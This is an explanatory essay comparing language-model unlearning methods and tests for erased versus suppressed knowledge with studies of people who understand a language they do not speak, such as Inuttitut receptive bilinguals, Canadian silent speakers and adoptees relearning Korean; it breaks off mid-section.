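# Whether a language model still understands what it has been trained never to say

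## Knowledge, expression and the ways a model is trained not to say something

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. It picks up facts, phrasing and entire languages, including some things its developers would rather leave out, such as a private person's details, passages from a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without that text is too expensive to repeat for every complaint, so developers alter the finished model, by further training or by editing, to remove the influence of the chosen data or knowledge. This is called unlearning. The altered model usually stops giving the unwanted answers, but it is harder to establish whether it has also lost the knowledge behind them.

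Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 invented authors, so that researchers could teach a model facts it cannot have met anywhere else and then try to remove some of them. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught the English biographies to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which then scored 93 on a measure of agreement with the true answers. For two invented authors at a time, they then trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to facts such as the author's birthplace, and its score on those authors dropped by 90 points.

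Such a drop could have three explanations. Under *erasure*, the knowledge is gone, and the model behaves on every test like one that never learned it. Under *suppression*, the knowledge remains in the network, but training has made the model less likely to express it. Under *partial damage*, training has destroyed or blurred some of the stored facts and left the rest. Choosing between these explanations requires separating two abilities. *Expression* is producing the knowledge in output, for example by stating the fact, writing the word or speaking the language, and an answer of "I don't know" is evidence only about this ability. *Comprehension* is using the knowledge correctly when it appears in the input, for example by recognising the right birthplace in a list, translating a sentence about it, judging whether the sentence is true or reasoning from it.

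Four tests bear on whether a model understands a fact and on what underlies that understanding. A researcher can ask the model to pick the author's true birthplace from a list that includes false ones, or ask the question in another language. She can also train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the answer from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). In the relearning test, she teaches the model the fact again and measures how quickly it learns it. She compares each result with that of a never-trained control, a model whose training data never included the author.

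| Test | Erasure predicts | Suppression predicts | Partial damage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The control's score | A score near the original model's | A middling score, uneven from fact to fact |
| Translation | The control's score in every language | Correct answers in any language the suppression did not reach | Weak answers in every language |
| Internal reading | No more than the same kind of probe finds in the control | Nearly as much as before unlearning | Some facts legible, others not |
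| Retraining | The control's pace of learning | A much faster return | A somewhat faster return |

Results are usually less clear than these predictions. If the model passes even one test that the control fails, the knowledge was not completely erased. Failure on all four is strong evidence of erasure only if the tests are sensitive. In the translation test, for example, the Qwen model that scored 93 in English scored only 14 in Chinese before any unlearning, so a low Chinese score afterwards would be weak evidence of erasure. Partial damage is also hard to distinguish from moderate suppression, because either could leave a fact that a probe reads only some of the time.

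### One output channel

A person who cannot produce a word can still point at the object it names, and a receptive bilingual, who understands a second language but speaks little or none of it, can reply in the first. A text model can show what it understands only by producing text. Even choosing option B from a list requires it to output the letter B, so unlearning that disturbs output in general will also lower its score on recognition tests.

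Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using a four-choice test of hazardous biology. One unlearned model answered with a bare letter only 40% of the time. The rest of its answers were refusals, explanations or gibberish, and the researchers scored these at 25%, the rate expected from blind guessing. The model's overall score fell from 66.5% before unlearning to about 30%, yet about 40% of its properly formed answers were right. A model unlearned by a different method gave a proper letter 90% of the time and still scored about 30%, so the same low score can have different causes. The researchers also ignored the written answers and read the probabilities of the four letters directly. They got much the same scores across methods, which suggests that malformed answers were not generally hiding intact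 knowledge.

That move, from answers to scores, is the usual way round the single channel. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build a definition of knowledge on it. Take every pair of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to a question; the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

knowledge = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

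The score can come from the probability that the model produces the answer, which measures expression. It can also come from the probability of the word "True" when a researcher asks the model whether a given answer is correct, which is closer to comprehension. A third source is a probe, which the definition assumes was never trained on the fact in question, because otherwise the answer could have come from the probe rather than the model.

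On about 1,700 questions and three open models, the probe ranked answers better than any score based on output probabilities. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Nobody had tried to unlearn anything in these models, so some gap between what a network encodes and what it outputs is normal. If a probe finds the birthplace in an unlearned model but not in the control, then the fact was not erased. But to attribute the missing answer to unlearning, a researcher would also need to know how large the gap was beforehand.

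What counts as comprehension also depends on what the developer wants the model to lose. Understanding a language requires thousands of words and the rules for combining them, and a listener can do it well or badly, often with help from context, whereas knowing where an author was born requires only one association. Research on people who understand more than they can say mostly concerns languages, and most unlearning research concerns facts, so findings from one apply to the other only by analogy. A model that loses a birthplace keeps all the English it needs to discuss birthplaces. A model trained never to write German might stop producing German sentences and still answer in English about a German text.

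### How training removes an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose a city's name takes two tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first and 0.8 to the second given the first. The full name then has a probability of 0.72. If training lowers the first token's probability to 0.01, the name's probability falls to 0.008, even though the second token's probability hasn't changed. Training can therefore suppress an answer by making only its beginning unlikely. A model set to always write the most likely token will never write the city's name if another first token is even slightly more likely. Maini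 and colleagues use the term "illusion of forgetting" for cases where a model begins to answer wrongly but still assigns the true answer the same probability as before.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct text. Most unlearning by further training keeps this machinery and changes the loss. In the survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, the general form is

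total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is measured on the forget set, the examples the model is supposed to lose, and falls as the model stops reproducing them. The retain loss is measured on the retain set, where the model must stay as good as before, and rises if its performance there drops. For the retain loss, developers use either the ordinary training loss or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have drifted from the original's. The retain loss is weighted by λ. Nothing protects the model's other abilities if λ is zero, and the model hardly changes if λ is very high. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the weight from 0 to 5 while unlearning 20 of the invented authors. General performance rose across the whole range, but the match with a model that never saw those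 authors improved only up to a weight of about 2 and then got worse.

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. In refusal training, the simplest method, the developer keeps the questions, replaces the true answers with stock refusals and trains as usual. Maini and colleagues used about 100 refusals, including "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is false in this setting. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, object that a model can refuse to answer about a person only if it still contains knowledge of that person. They are right about the name, since a model that refuses questions about one author and answers them about another has to distinguish the two. But this doesn't show that the model still knows the author's birthplace, because a developer could train a model that had never seen the biography to refuse questions containing the same name.

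Preference training towards "I don't know" works on both answers at once. Xiang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model to favour one response over another:

forget loss = average of −(1/β) log σ(β log(r/r₀) − β log(p/p₀))

Here p is the present probability of the true answer and p₀ its probability before unlearning; r and r₀ are the same two quantities for "I don't know". The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the true answer. It depends only on the relative probabilities of these two outputs, not on what the network stores. Zhang and colleagues found that the refusals also spread beyond their targets, and models trained by this method or the plainer one tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions as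 well.

Gradient ascent offers no replacement answer. It runs training backwards on the forget set:

forget loss = average of log p

Reducing this loss makes the true answer less likely, and the loss has no lower bound, because log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple classifier in which the gradient from an already forgotten example stays about the same size, so the weights keep moving away at a steady rate. A language model trained this way ends up producing gibberish. Even with a retain loss added, one of the models that Maini and colleagues trained to forget answered a question about an author's career plans with a sentence that trailed off into "running running running".

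Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, drops the preferred answer from DPO and keeps only the unwanted one:

forget loss = average of (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the factor is a fifth when the answer has a ninth of its former probability. In the simple classifier, the weights then drift in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps rather than the number itself. On the invented authors, NPO with a retain loss produced fluent answers with the wrong details, as one would also expect from a model that had never been trained on them. But the factor depends only on p and p₀, so the training pressure fades once the model is unlikely to output the true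 answer, regardless of what else the network holds.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, left the answers alone and scrambled the internal representations. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), picks one layer of the network and one random direction u, which stays fixed throughout:

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖²

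In these formulas, h is the activations at that layer, h₀ is the original model's activations on the same text, and c is the size of the target. Training drives the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless vector that later layers cannot use, while keeping those on harmless text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues present the method as removing knowledge, but Ren and colleagues class it as suppression.

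A developer can also switch off features using a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. The developer looks for features that are often active on the forget set and rarely on the retain set, and forces them to a negative value whenever the model runs. Ren and colleagues describe the technique as acting on activations during use, without retraining the model. Because the weights don't change, the technique by design suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

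The other methods do not necessarily do what they are intended to do. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of training data on the model's parameters, from suppression, which targets information in the model's outputs, and warns against treating them as interchangeable. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended for removal, but find neither a theoretical guarantee nor direct evidence that gradient ascent and its variants achieve it.

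### The never-trained control

To find out what an unlearning method did, a researcher needs to know how a model without the knowledge would score, which is seldom zero. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose each author's name to suit the place and year of birth, so a model that never saw the biography might well guess the country from the name. Before any training on the biographies, the open model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, and training raised the score to 0.98. An unlearned model that scored zero would have overshot, because it would be avoiding the right answer more reliably than a model that had never learned it.

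Hence the standard that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to make part of the word itself. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that satisfy

distance(unlearned model, model retrained without the forget set) ≤ τ

for some stated measure of distance and some small tolerance τ. Refusal, suppression and editing may serve good purposes, in their view, but need other names and other tests. The objection they take up at most length is that a retrained model may not be what anyone wants to deploy, since it can invent answers where it lacks evidence. Their reply is that the comparison concerns the influence of data and promises nothing about good behaviour. That seems right for judging a claim of erasure, even if a developer who only needs a model to keep quiet can reasonably settle for less.

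TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, puts the standard into practice. Each of its 200 authors comes with 20 question-answer pairs, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors while keeping the rest. The control is cheap, because the facts enter only through a short extra round of training: researchers repeat that round without the forget set. For each forgotten question they then compute a truth ratio,

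truth ratio = average probability of several false answers ÷ probability of a reworded true answer

with every probability adjusted for length. The ratio is low when the model still favours the truth. A statistical test compares the spread of ratios in the unlearned model with that in the control, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

In the original experiments, none of four basic methods passed when forgetting two authors. Zhang and colleagues later got some basic methods to pass on that task, scoring each at its best point in training. A pass is modest evidence, because it means only that the test detected no difference, and two authors supply just 40 questions for detecting one. Maini and colleagues also point out that a model producing gibberish can pass, since it gives true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities, so they score general performance as well.

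The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests a model's hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions. Unlearning succeeds if the model's accuracy falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing. The unlearning method RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions.

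Blind guessing is a poor substitute for a control, because a model that had read no hazardous text could still work out some answers from general biology. Retraining a large model without the relevant documents is usually impractical, but Yoon and colleagues accept stand-ins if researchers declare them, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the data was added. They also point out an ambiguity in what the control must lack. If the same fact appears in documents that the developer keeps, a model retrained without the deleted ones will still state it, and a correctly unlearned model should too. Testing a claim to have removed the influence of certain documents requires a control trained without those documents, while testing a claim of erasure requires one that lacks the knowledge from every source. The two controls are the same model for TOFU's invented authors, but not for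 a real person or a branch of biology.

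## People who understand a language they do not speak

Many receptive bilinguals understand the language of their parents or grandparents but do not speak it. Linguists had hardly tested what such people know before *Comprehension of Labrador Inuttitut functional morphology by receptive bilinguals* (Sherkina-Lieber, 2011), which reports six tests given to a group of them in Nain, an Inuit community in northern Labrador. English has been replacing Inuttitut, the community's dialect of Inuktitut, especially since the early 1950s, when English became the only language of instruction in the schools.

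Twenty-eight residents took part in the summer of 2008. Eight spoke both languages fluently, and the other twenty said that they understood Inuttitut but did not speak it. Seventeen of the twenty estimated that they understood at least 70% of what they heard. The other three estimated about a quarter, and Sherkina-Lieber analysed them separately as a low-proficiency group. One of the seventeen translated for her daughter, who was one of the three.

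If the seventeen knew the language fully and had trouble only with speaking it, which would be the human equivalent of pure suppression, they would match the fluent speakers on every comprehension test. If their knowledge had gaps, the gaps should appear in comprehension too, unless the test left another way to reach the answer.

### Stories, words and pictures

Each participant listened to two recorded stories in Inuttitut about hunting and fishing trips, each two to three minutes long, and retold them in English. Sherkina-Lieber counted how many items each retelling included from a checklist of the story's main information. The receptive bilinguals recalled 44.2% of the items from the first story and 52.2% from the second, while the fluent speakers recalled 51.8% and 53%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Neither group did better on a third story, told in English, so the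 omissions probably reflect memory and style of retelling more than language.

The low-proficiency group recalled 28.4% and 21.2% of the two Inuttitut stories. They recalled only 16.1% of the English story, although English is the only language they speak fluently, so their recall scores may understate how much Inuttitut they understood.

Participants were asked to translate 97 common words. The receptive bilinguals translated 85.1% correctly, the fluent speakers 95.4%, and the low-proficiency group 45.4%. The difference between the receptive bilinguals and the fluent speakers was significant, but ten of the seventeen receptive bilinguals scored within the fluent speakers' range when near misses earned partial credit. Some of the near misses suggest how participants had learned the words. One participant translated the word for summer as "spring" and explained that the seasons were easy to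 mix up. Several gave "daycare" for *piguttuk*, which means flower but is also the name of the daycare in Nain.

Speaking was much harder. Each participant described four pictures of a boy who goes out to play in the snow. The receptive bilinguals produced an average of 9.8 words, compared with 23.9 for the fluent speakers, and about 35% of their words contained an error. They needed more than one attempt at 16% of their words, compared with 4% for the fluent speakers. A third of the receptive bilinguals put Inuttitut words into English sentences, sometimes with English endings, as in *sinik-ing* for "sleeping". All of them could still say something, as could the three low-proficiency participants, although they had all said they did not speak Inuttitut.

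In another test, participants did not have to find the words themselves. Sherkina-Lieber asked them to repeat ten long Inuttitut words, each of which makes a full sentence, such as "I don't really like going to school". The fluent speakers repeated an average of 6.6 words exactly, and the receptive bilinguals 1.6. Hearing a word again did not help. The receptive bilinguals reproduced 83.5% of the roots, which carry the core of the meaning, but only 47.5% of the suffixes in the middle of the word.

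In 28 cases, spread over thirteen people, a receptive bilingual failed to repeat a word but still gave an exact or detailed English translation of it. This is the study's most direct evidence that comprehension can be separate from expression, because the person had just heard the word. They may not all have understood every suffix, since a detailed translation can leave something out.

### Gaps in the grammar

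An Inuttitut verb begins with a root and finishes with an ending that marks who is acting and the type of sentence. Suffixes for things like tense, negation and wanting go between them. *Pisugumavunga*, "I want to walk", consists of a root for walking, *-guma-* for wanting and *-vunga* for "I". A listener who recognizes only the root can often guess the rest from the situation, so a story test may overstate how much grammar people know.

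To rule out that guess, Sherkina-Lieber wrote short items in which the answer depended on a single suffix. In one, participants heard that a river was full of char and that Johnny would go fishing there, and then had to say whether he had already gone or would go soon, which only the tense suffix showed.

| What the suffix or ending shows | Fluent (8) | Receptive (17) | Low proficiency (3) | Guessing |
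|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past or future | 89.4% | 81.8% | 45.0% | 50% |
| Today or some other day | 89.4% | 65.3% | 46.7% | 50% |
| Usually or right now | 86.6% | 81.9% | 45.2% | 50% |
| Still happening or finished | 77.5% | 79.4% | 53.3% | 50% |
| Who did it to whom | 84.4% | 75.7% | 33.3% | 25% |

The receptive bilinguals differed significantly from the fluent speakers only in telling whether something happened today or on another day. With groups this small, the other comparisons could easily have missed a modest difference, but the scores were far above guessing. Inuttitut has one past suffix for earlier today and another for before today, and it divides the future the same way. English has no such suffixes. Seven of the seventeen receptive bilinguals showed no knowledge of the distinction, and some of the low scorers told Sherkina-Lieber that they had not known it existed.

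She discarded a further set of items about who was acting because the fluent speakers got only 47.9% of them right, so a low score on them would not show that anyone else lacked understanding.

In the last test, participants heard pairs of sentences that differed in one detail and said which, if either, was ungrammatical. On pairs that contained an error, the receptive bilinguals averaged 72.8% and the fluent speakers 93.8%, while guessing would give about 33%. The receptive bilinguals did best (83.8%) when the tense suffix and the final ending had changed places, and worst (58.8%) when a noun lacked a required case ending. Sherkina-Lieber, Perez-Leroux and Johns published the judgment study separately in *Grammar without speech production* (2011) and concluded that receptive bilinguals are sensitive to violations of grammar, though less so than fluent speakers.

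Even the low-proficiency group noticed 91.7% of the misplaced verb endings. But two of the three preferred any noun with an audible case ending, whether or not the ending belonged there. They apparently knew that Inuttitut words need endings and where the endings go, but not which ending a sentence required.

### Incomplete knowledge or blocked speech

Sherkina-Lieber argues from these results that receptive bilinguals have incomplete knowledge, and that the gaps impair speech more than comprehension. Some gaps are whole missing categories. Many of the seventeen, for example, lack the distinction between today and another day. Other gaps are weak connections between a category and the forms that express it, so people may know that a noun takes a case ending but be unsure which one.

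A listener can often understand a sentence without knowing its grammatical endings. If Johnny sees a house, the listener doesn't need a case ending to know who is seeing what. But a speaker has to choose an ending in almost every sentence, and leaving it out is also a mistake. Someone who knows two future suffixes but not how they differ can understand either as "later", yet has no basis for choosing between them. The picture descriptions included wrong choices of this kind, such as a verb meaning "I am sliding" that was meant to describe the boy.

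Recognising a form and producing it use the same knowledge, but recognition can succeed with less of it. This is the main objection to treating good comprehension as evidence that a person knows a language fully and is only blocked from speaking it.

Several results support the objection. Receptive bilinguals who scored higher on the grammar tests also repeated more pieces of the long words. The rank correlation between repetition and the judgment test was 0.86, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked people in exactly the same order. When Sherkina-Lieber asked why they did not speak, fourteen of the seventeen said that putting words together was difficult, and hardly anyone blamed a small vocabulary.

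Missing grammar cannot easily explain all of their difficulty with speaking, though, because the people who understood best did not also speak best. The average length of people's sentences in the picture task had almost no correlation with how well they understood the suffixes (0.04) or recalled the stories (0.02). Some of the weakest speakers had average or better comprehension. The measure is noisy, with only seventeen people each producing a handful of sentences, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But the result fits what Sherkina-Lieber says about practice. Her participants had spent far more time listening to Inuttitut than speaking it, and many avoided speaking for fear of making mistakes. One reported forgetting simple words after becoming flustered.

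The help she attributes to context must come largely from the other words and from knowing what people are likely to say, rather than from gestures and surroundings, because most of the seventeen said they understood Inuttitut as well on the telephone or radio as face to face. In the suffix test, where the items were designed to make such help useless, the low-proficiency group fell to about the level of guessing on most distinctions, while the seventeen stayed well above it.

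The tests had no control group of people who knew no Inuttitut. Those guessing rates partly make up for this, but they do not help with the stories, where someone who did not know the language might have recognised a name or two and guessed the topic.

Most of the seventeen people tested seem to lack some of the knowledge they would need to speak the language. Only three could reliably tell from each of the four tense suffixes whether a sentence was about today or another day, and the tests covered only basic grammar, most of which children acquire before they start school. The strongest few may know nearly everything they would need and be held back mainly by fear or lack of practice.

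The same problem arises when a model picks the right birthplace from a list but fails to state it, because a weakened association might still favour the right city among four yet be too weak to produce its name unaided. The Inuttitut study was informative because it tested many separate pieces of knowledge, each with its own chance of being guessed correctly, and found some nearly intact and others absent.

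### Several routes to the same silence

People can understand more than they say even when nobody has discouraged them from speaking. Keller, Troesch and Grob report in *A large receptive–expressive gap in bilingual children* (2015) that children still growing up with two languages can understand far more than they express. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues found that networks encode answers they do not output, even when nobody has tried to make them forget.

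Children can also keep learning a language during a period when they don't speak it. Sherkina-Lieber recounts two cases from the linguist Jürgen Meisel of children who were acquiring German and French and for a time spoke no French, though they still heard it. When they started speaking it again, their French sentences were no shorter than before and continued to lengthen. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

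Adults come to understand a language they do not speak in different ways. Some never learned the language and follow it because it resembles one they know, as a Portuguese speaker may follow Spanish, with or without having heard it before. Others acquired it, either at home as a heritage language or later as a second or foreign one. A Portuguese speaker's good score on a Spanish comprehension test reflects what the speaker can work out from Portuguese, so it is not evidence of stored knowledge of Spanish. Similarly, if a model guesses an author's country correctly from the sound of the name, that is not evidence that it had stored the fact.

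The seventeen people in Nain shared Inuttitut as a heritage language, but their histories with it varied. Five said they had spoken it fluently as children and lost the ability during their school years, a case of language attrition. Nine said they had never spoken it fluently, and two could not remember. Those who had never been fluent typically grew up overhearing the language. Their bilingual parents spoke English to them, while parents and grandparents spoke Inuttitut to one another.

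How much English the parents spoke seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who spoke little used Inuttitut with their children because they had no alternative, while those who could speak English tended to do so, probably hoping it would help the children at school. Many also dropped single Inuttitut words into English sentences, as in "don't *katak*" for "don't fall". A child who hears such speech hears plenty of Inuttitut roots but few of the endings, which is roughly the pattern the tests showed decades later.

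### Silent speakers

In Canada, people who work on Indigenous languages use the term "silent speakers" for those who understand their language but do not speak it. Statistics Canada's *Silent speakers of Indigenous languages in Canada* (2026) defines them as people who have an Indigenous mother tongue and still understand it, but cannot speak it well enough to hold a conversation. In the 2021 census, there were 14,020 of them, or 7.6% of the 185,510 people with an Indigenous mother tongue.

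The share of silent speakers, who understand a language but do not speak it, varied widely by language. It was 46% for the Tutchone languages of Yukon and 2% for Inuktitut, though it reached 9% of people with an Inuit mother tongue in Nunatsiavut, the Inuit region that includes Nain. Small and badly endangered languages tended to have the highest shares. Bigger languages had the most silent speakers, with Cree and Ojibway together accounting for 59% of the total.

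In communities that took part in every census over the period, silent speakers rose from 5.9% of people with an Indigenous mother tongue in 2001 to 7.1% in 2011 and 7.6% in 2021. The number of silent speakers grew by about 2,500 between 2001 and 2011. It hardly changed over the next decade, and the share rose because fewer people had an Indigenous mother tongue.

Silent speakers were slightly older on average than active speakers (40 against 38) and more often female (55.3% against 51.9%). They were also more likely to live apart from any family (17% against 10%) and to live in big cities. They had more schooling but somewhat lower incomes and higher unemployment. Statistics Canada suggests that having no relatives to talk to may contribute to silence, and a 2025 release from the agency also mentions disuse over time and the lack of a community of speakers. The census cannot establish which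 came first, for example whether someone stopped speaking Cree before or after moving to Winnipeg.

The figures also combine people with different histories. The profile describes silent speakers as people who can "no longer" converse, yet about 6% of them were under five years old, and few of those children can have lost earlier fluency. An overhearer who counts English as a mother tongue would presumably not appear in the figures at all. The census also relies on self-reports. In Nain, people's ratings of their comprehension agreed moderately well with their scores on the stories, but their ratings of their speech did not reliably match how they spoke. The one receptive bilingual who claimed to speak in full sentences performed below the group's average in the picture task.

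Some silent speakers spoke their language until adults punished them for it. Canada's residential schools were boarding schools that separated Indigenous children from their families and tried to replace their languages with English or French. Sherkina-Lieber reports that teachers in Nain and in residential schools elsewhere discouraged children from speaking Inuttitut and punished those who did, sometimes physically. One of the seventeen had attended a residential school, where white people mocked the use of Inuttitut and said it was not allowed. At home, other Inuit called the child white for having been away.

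Shame came from within families as well. Ten of the seventeen gave other people's reactions as a reason for not speaking. One remembered saying a wrong word at about the age of six, hearing the whole family laugh and deciding, "I'll never speak Inuttitut again." The five who had once been fluent said that as their Inuttitut weakened, people commented on their mistakes, so they spoke less and it weakened further. Several participants said that fluent speakers had become more encouraging only recently.

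Punishment at school does not by itself explain who stopped speaking Inuttitut. Seven of the eight fluent speakers also went to school in the years when teachers punished children for speaking it, and they still speak it today. Most of them grew up in homes where the adults spoke little or no English, so they knew Inuttitut well before they started school and returned to it in the evening. None of the seventeen people who understand Inuttitut but do not speak it came from a home where it was the only language. How much of the language a child had already learned, and how much they could still hear and use it, seem to have mattered along with the punishment.

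Two of the eight fluent speakers had lost their Inuttitut and later relearned it. The lessons available to the others often did not fit their needs. Participants recalled school classes on colours, animals and telling the time, most of which they already knew. An earlier study of an Inuttitut course had found that receptive bilinguals started with large vocabularies but struggled when the teaching turned to grammar.

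The First Peoples' Cultural Council, an organisation in British Columbia that supports Indigenous languages, offers a ten-week course for silent speakers called Reclaiming My Language. Statistics Canada cites the programme but gives no results. Comparing silent speakers with complete beginners over the same ten weeks would help to show how much knowledge the silent speakers had kept. It would also help to record how much they spoke and how many errors they made. If fear had been the main obstacle, they should begin to speak more, perhaps with as many errors as before, whereas if they were filling gaps in their grammar, they should make fewer errors.

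Of these groups, the former speakers who stopped using the language after punishment or ridicule most resemble a model penalised for its output. They went on understanding much of what they heard, and the comparison extends only to that retained understanding. Changing a network's weights is nothing like adults coercing and humiliating children. The former speakers also heard and used less Inuttitut as the years passed, so they have probably forgotten, or never had the chance to learn, some of what they cannot say now.

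The overhearers never learned to speak the language fluently, and the Portuguese speaker who follows Spanish may never have tried to speak it. Neither has a close counterpart among language models, because a model learns from a text by practising how to continue it. It has therefore practised writing everything it read in training.

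## Forgotten languages and what relearning reveals

The receptive bilinguals in Nain could understand spoken Inuttitut, but other people have lost a language so thoroughly that they can neither speak nor understand it. This is an extreme form of language attrition, the loss of a language, or of skill in it, through disuse or replacement by another. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these people from people who never learned the language, but the two groups may learn it at different speeds.

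People who stop using a language usually lose the ability to produce its words before the ability to recognise them. *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science* (Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer, 2019) reviews research on forgotten foreign languages. Studies of word production found clear losses within the first year of disuse, while studies of word recognition often found little or no loss after years. Much of the evidence for this contrast comes from comparing different groups of people, sometimes with different languages, and the reviewers want experiments that test both abilities on the same words. If the pattern holds, recognition tests detect remaining knowledge better than production tests do, though a person who fails both may still retain some.

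### Measuring memory by the effort it spares

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a way to look for such remnants in 1885. Using himself as the only subject, he learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. His measure, savings, is the share of the original effort that the earlier learning spared him:

savings = (original effort − relearning effort) ÷ original effort

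If a list took 20 minutes to learn and takes 12 minutes to relearn a month later, savings are (20 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.4. A score of 0 means relearning took as long as learning had, and a score of 1 means no relearning was needed. After one day, Ebbinghaus's own savings were 0.337, or about a third of the work.

A simple model in Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, explains how savings can register a memory too weak for recall. Suppose that every second of study adds the same amount, ν, to the strength of a memory, and that recall succeeds after L seconds, when the strength reaches νL. During the delay the strength falls to a fraction f of what it was. Relearning for L′ seconds has to supply the rest:

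νL = f × νL + νL′

Dividing by νL and rearranging gives

(L − L′) ÷ L = f

Savings therefore equal the fraction of the memory that remains, regardless of its original strength. A learner who has kept 30% of the required strength would fail to recite the list but would relearn it with 30% less effort.

The derivation assumes that learning proceeds at a steady rate, and Ebbinghaus's did. In one experiment he repeated lists a fixed number of times, then studied them the next day until he could recite them. Lists he had not studied before took 1,270 seconds. Under the model, 32 repetitions at about 40 seconds each should have cut the next day's work to about 840 seconds, and he needed 863. Nobody has shown that people learn a language this evenly, so a savings score from a language study can show that something remains, but not what percentage.

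Another difficulty is that people get better at learning. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before his experiments because he knew he would otherwise speed up simply by getting used to the syllables. An adult who returns to a childhood language has had decades to become a better learner, and might relearn it faster than they first learned it even with no memory of it.

### Old words and new words

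Researchers who study forgotten languages can't apply the formula directly, since nobody timed the original learning. Instead, they have a person study old words, which the person probably once knew, mixed with new words of similar difficulty. The new words provide a baseline for how well that person learns unfamiliar words. De Bot, Martens and Stoessel (2004) made this comparison in *Finding residual lexical knowledge* with American students of German and Dutch students of French, who did better on the old words.

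With this method, the researcher has to guess which words the person once knew. Those words may also be easier for everyone, because people tend to learn common and simple words first. Researchers can check for this by testing a comparison group that never knew the language. Isurin and Seidel (2015) did so in *Traces of Memory for a Lost Childhood Language*, their study of TJ, a woman adopted at the age of three who did not know her linguistic background. On delayed tests, she did better with words that a three-year-old speaker of her childhood language would probably have known than with words new to her. The comparison group showed no such difference, so the old words were apparently not just easier, though the finding rests on one person.

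Savings can also last a long time. De Bot and Stoessel (2000), in *In Search of Yesterday's Words*, tested two Germans who had learned Dutch as children and had not used it for 30 years. German helps with many Dutch words because the languages are closely related, but the participants also seemed to have kept words with no German counterpart. De Bot and Stoessel warn that it can be hard to tell real memory from well-developed learning strategies. They also tested whether relearning some words would bring back the rest of the set, but could not confirm that it did.

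*Reactivating a dormant vocabulary* (2005) offers similar evidence. After a short, intensive stay among speakers of a second language, people recovered many words, but mostly ones they had encountered again during the stay.

The largest of these studies, *Savings in the relearning of mission vocabulary* (2012), tested 304 returned missionaries who had learned Japanese or Korean. It found stronger savings than any earlier study of this kind had reported. The advantage appeared to shrink with time since return, but the people who had been back longest also tended to be older, which could slow learning for other reasons.

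### Korean consonants in the Netherlands

Children adopted into another country come closest to losing all contact with their first language. They may go from hearing it all day to never hearing it again, and those who could already talk begin to forget words within months. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, studied 29 adults, aged 32 on average, whom Dutch-speaking families had adopted from Korea. Fourteen had arrived before the age of six months. The other fifteen had arrived between the ages of 17 months and nearly six years, and would already have begun to talk. None had learned Korean since.

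The researchers compared the adoptees with 29 Dutch people who had never learned Korean, matched on characteristics such as age, education, visits to Korea and the number of languages they knew. Fifteen were siblings or partners of Korean adoptees, which should have reduced differences in upbringing and interest. The group serves the same purpose as a control model that was never trained on the material being tested.

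The task tested a distinction between Korean consonants that Dutch lacks. The Korean words for "moon", "daughter" and "mask" can differ only in their first consonant, and a Dutch listener hears all three consonants as some kind of *t*. Korean speakers tell them apart by the timing of the voice, the puff of air and the pitch of the following vowel. Over 10 to 12 days, each participant completed 13 training sessions of 75 trials. In each trial, they heard a made-up word, chose which of the three consonants it began with and found out whether they were right.

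Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, report that both groups were equally bad at hearing Korean sounds at the start. A test at that point would have found no sign that the adoptees had ever heard Korean. Both groups improved with training, but the adoptees learned faster, and their lead grew most in the first half.

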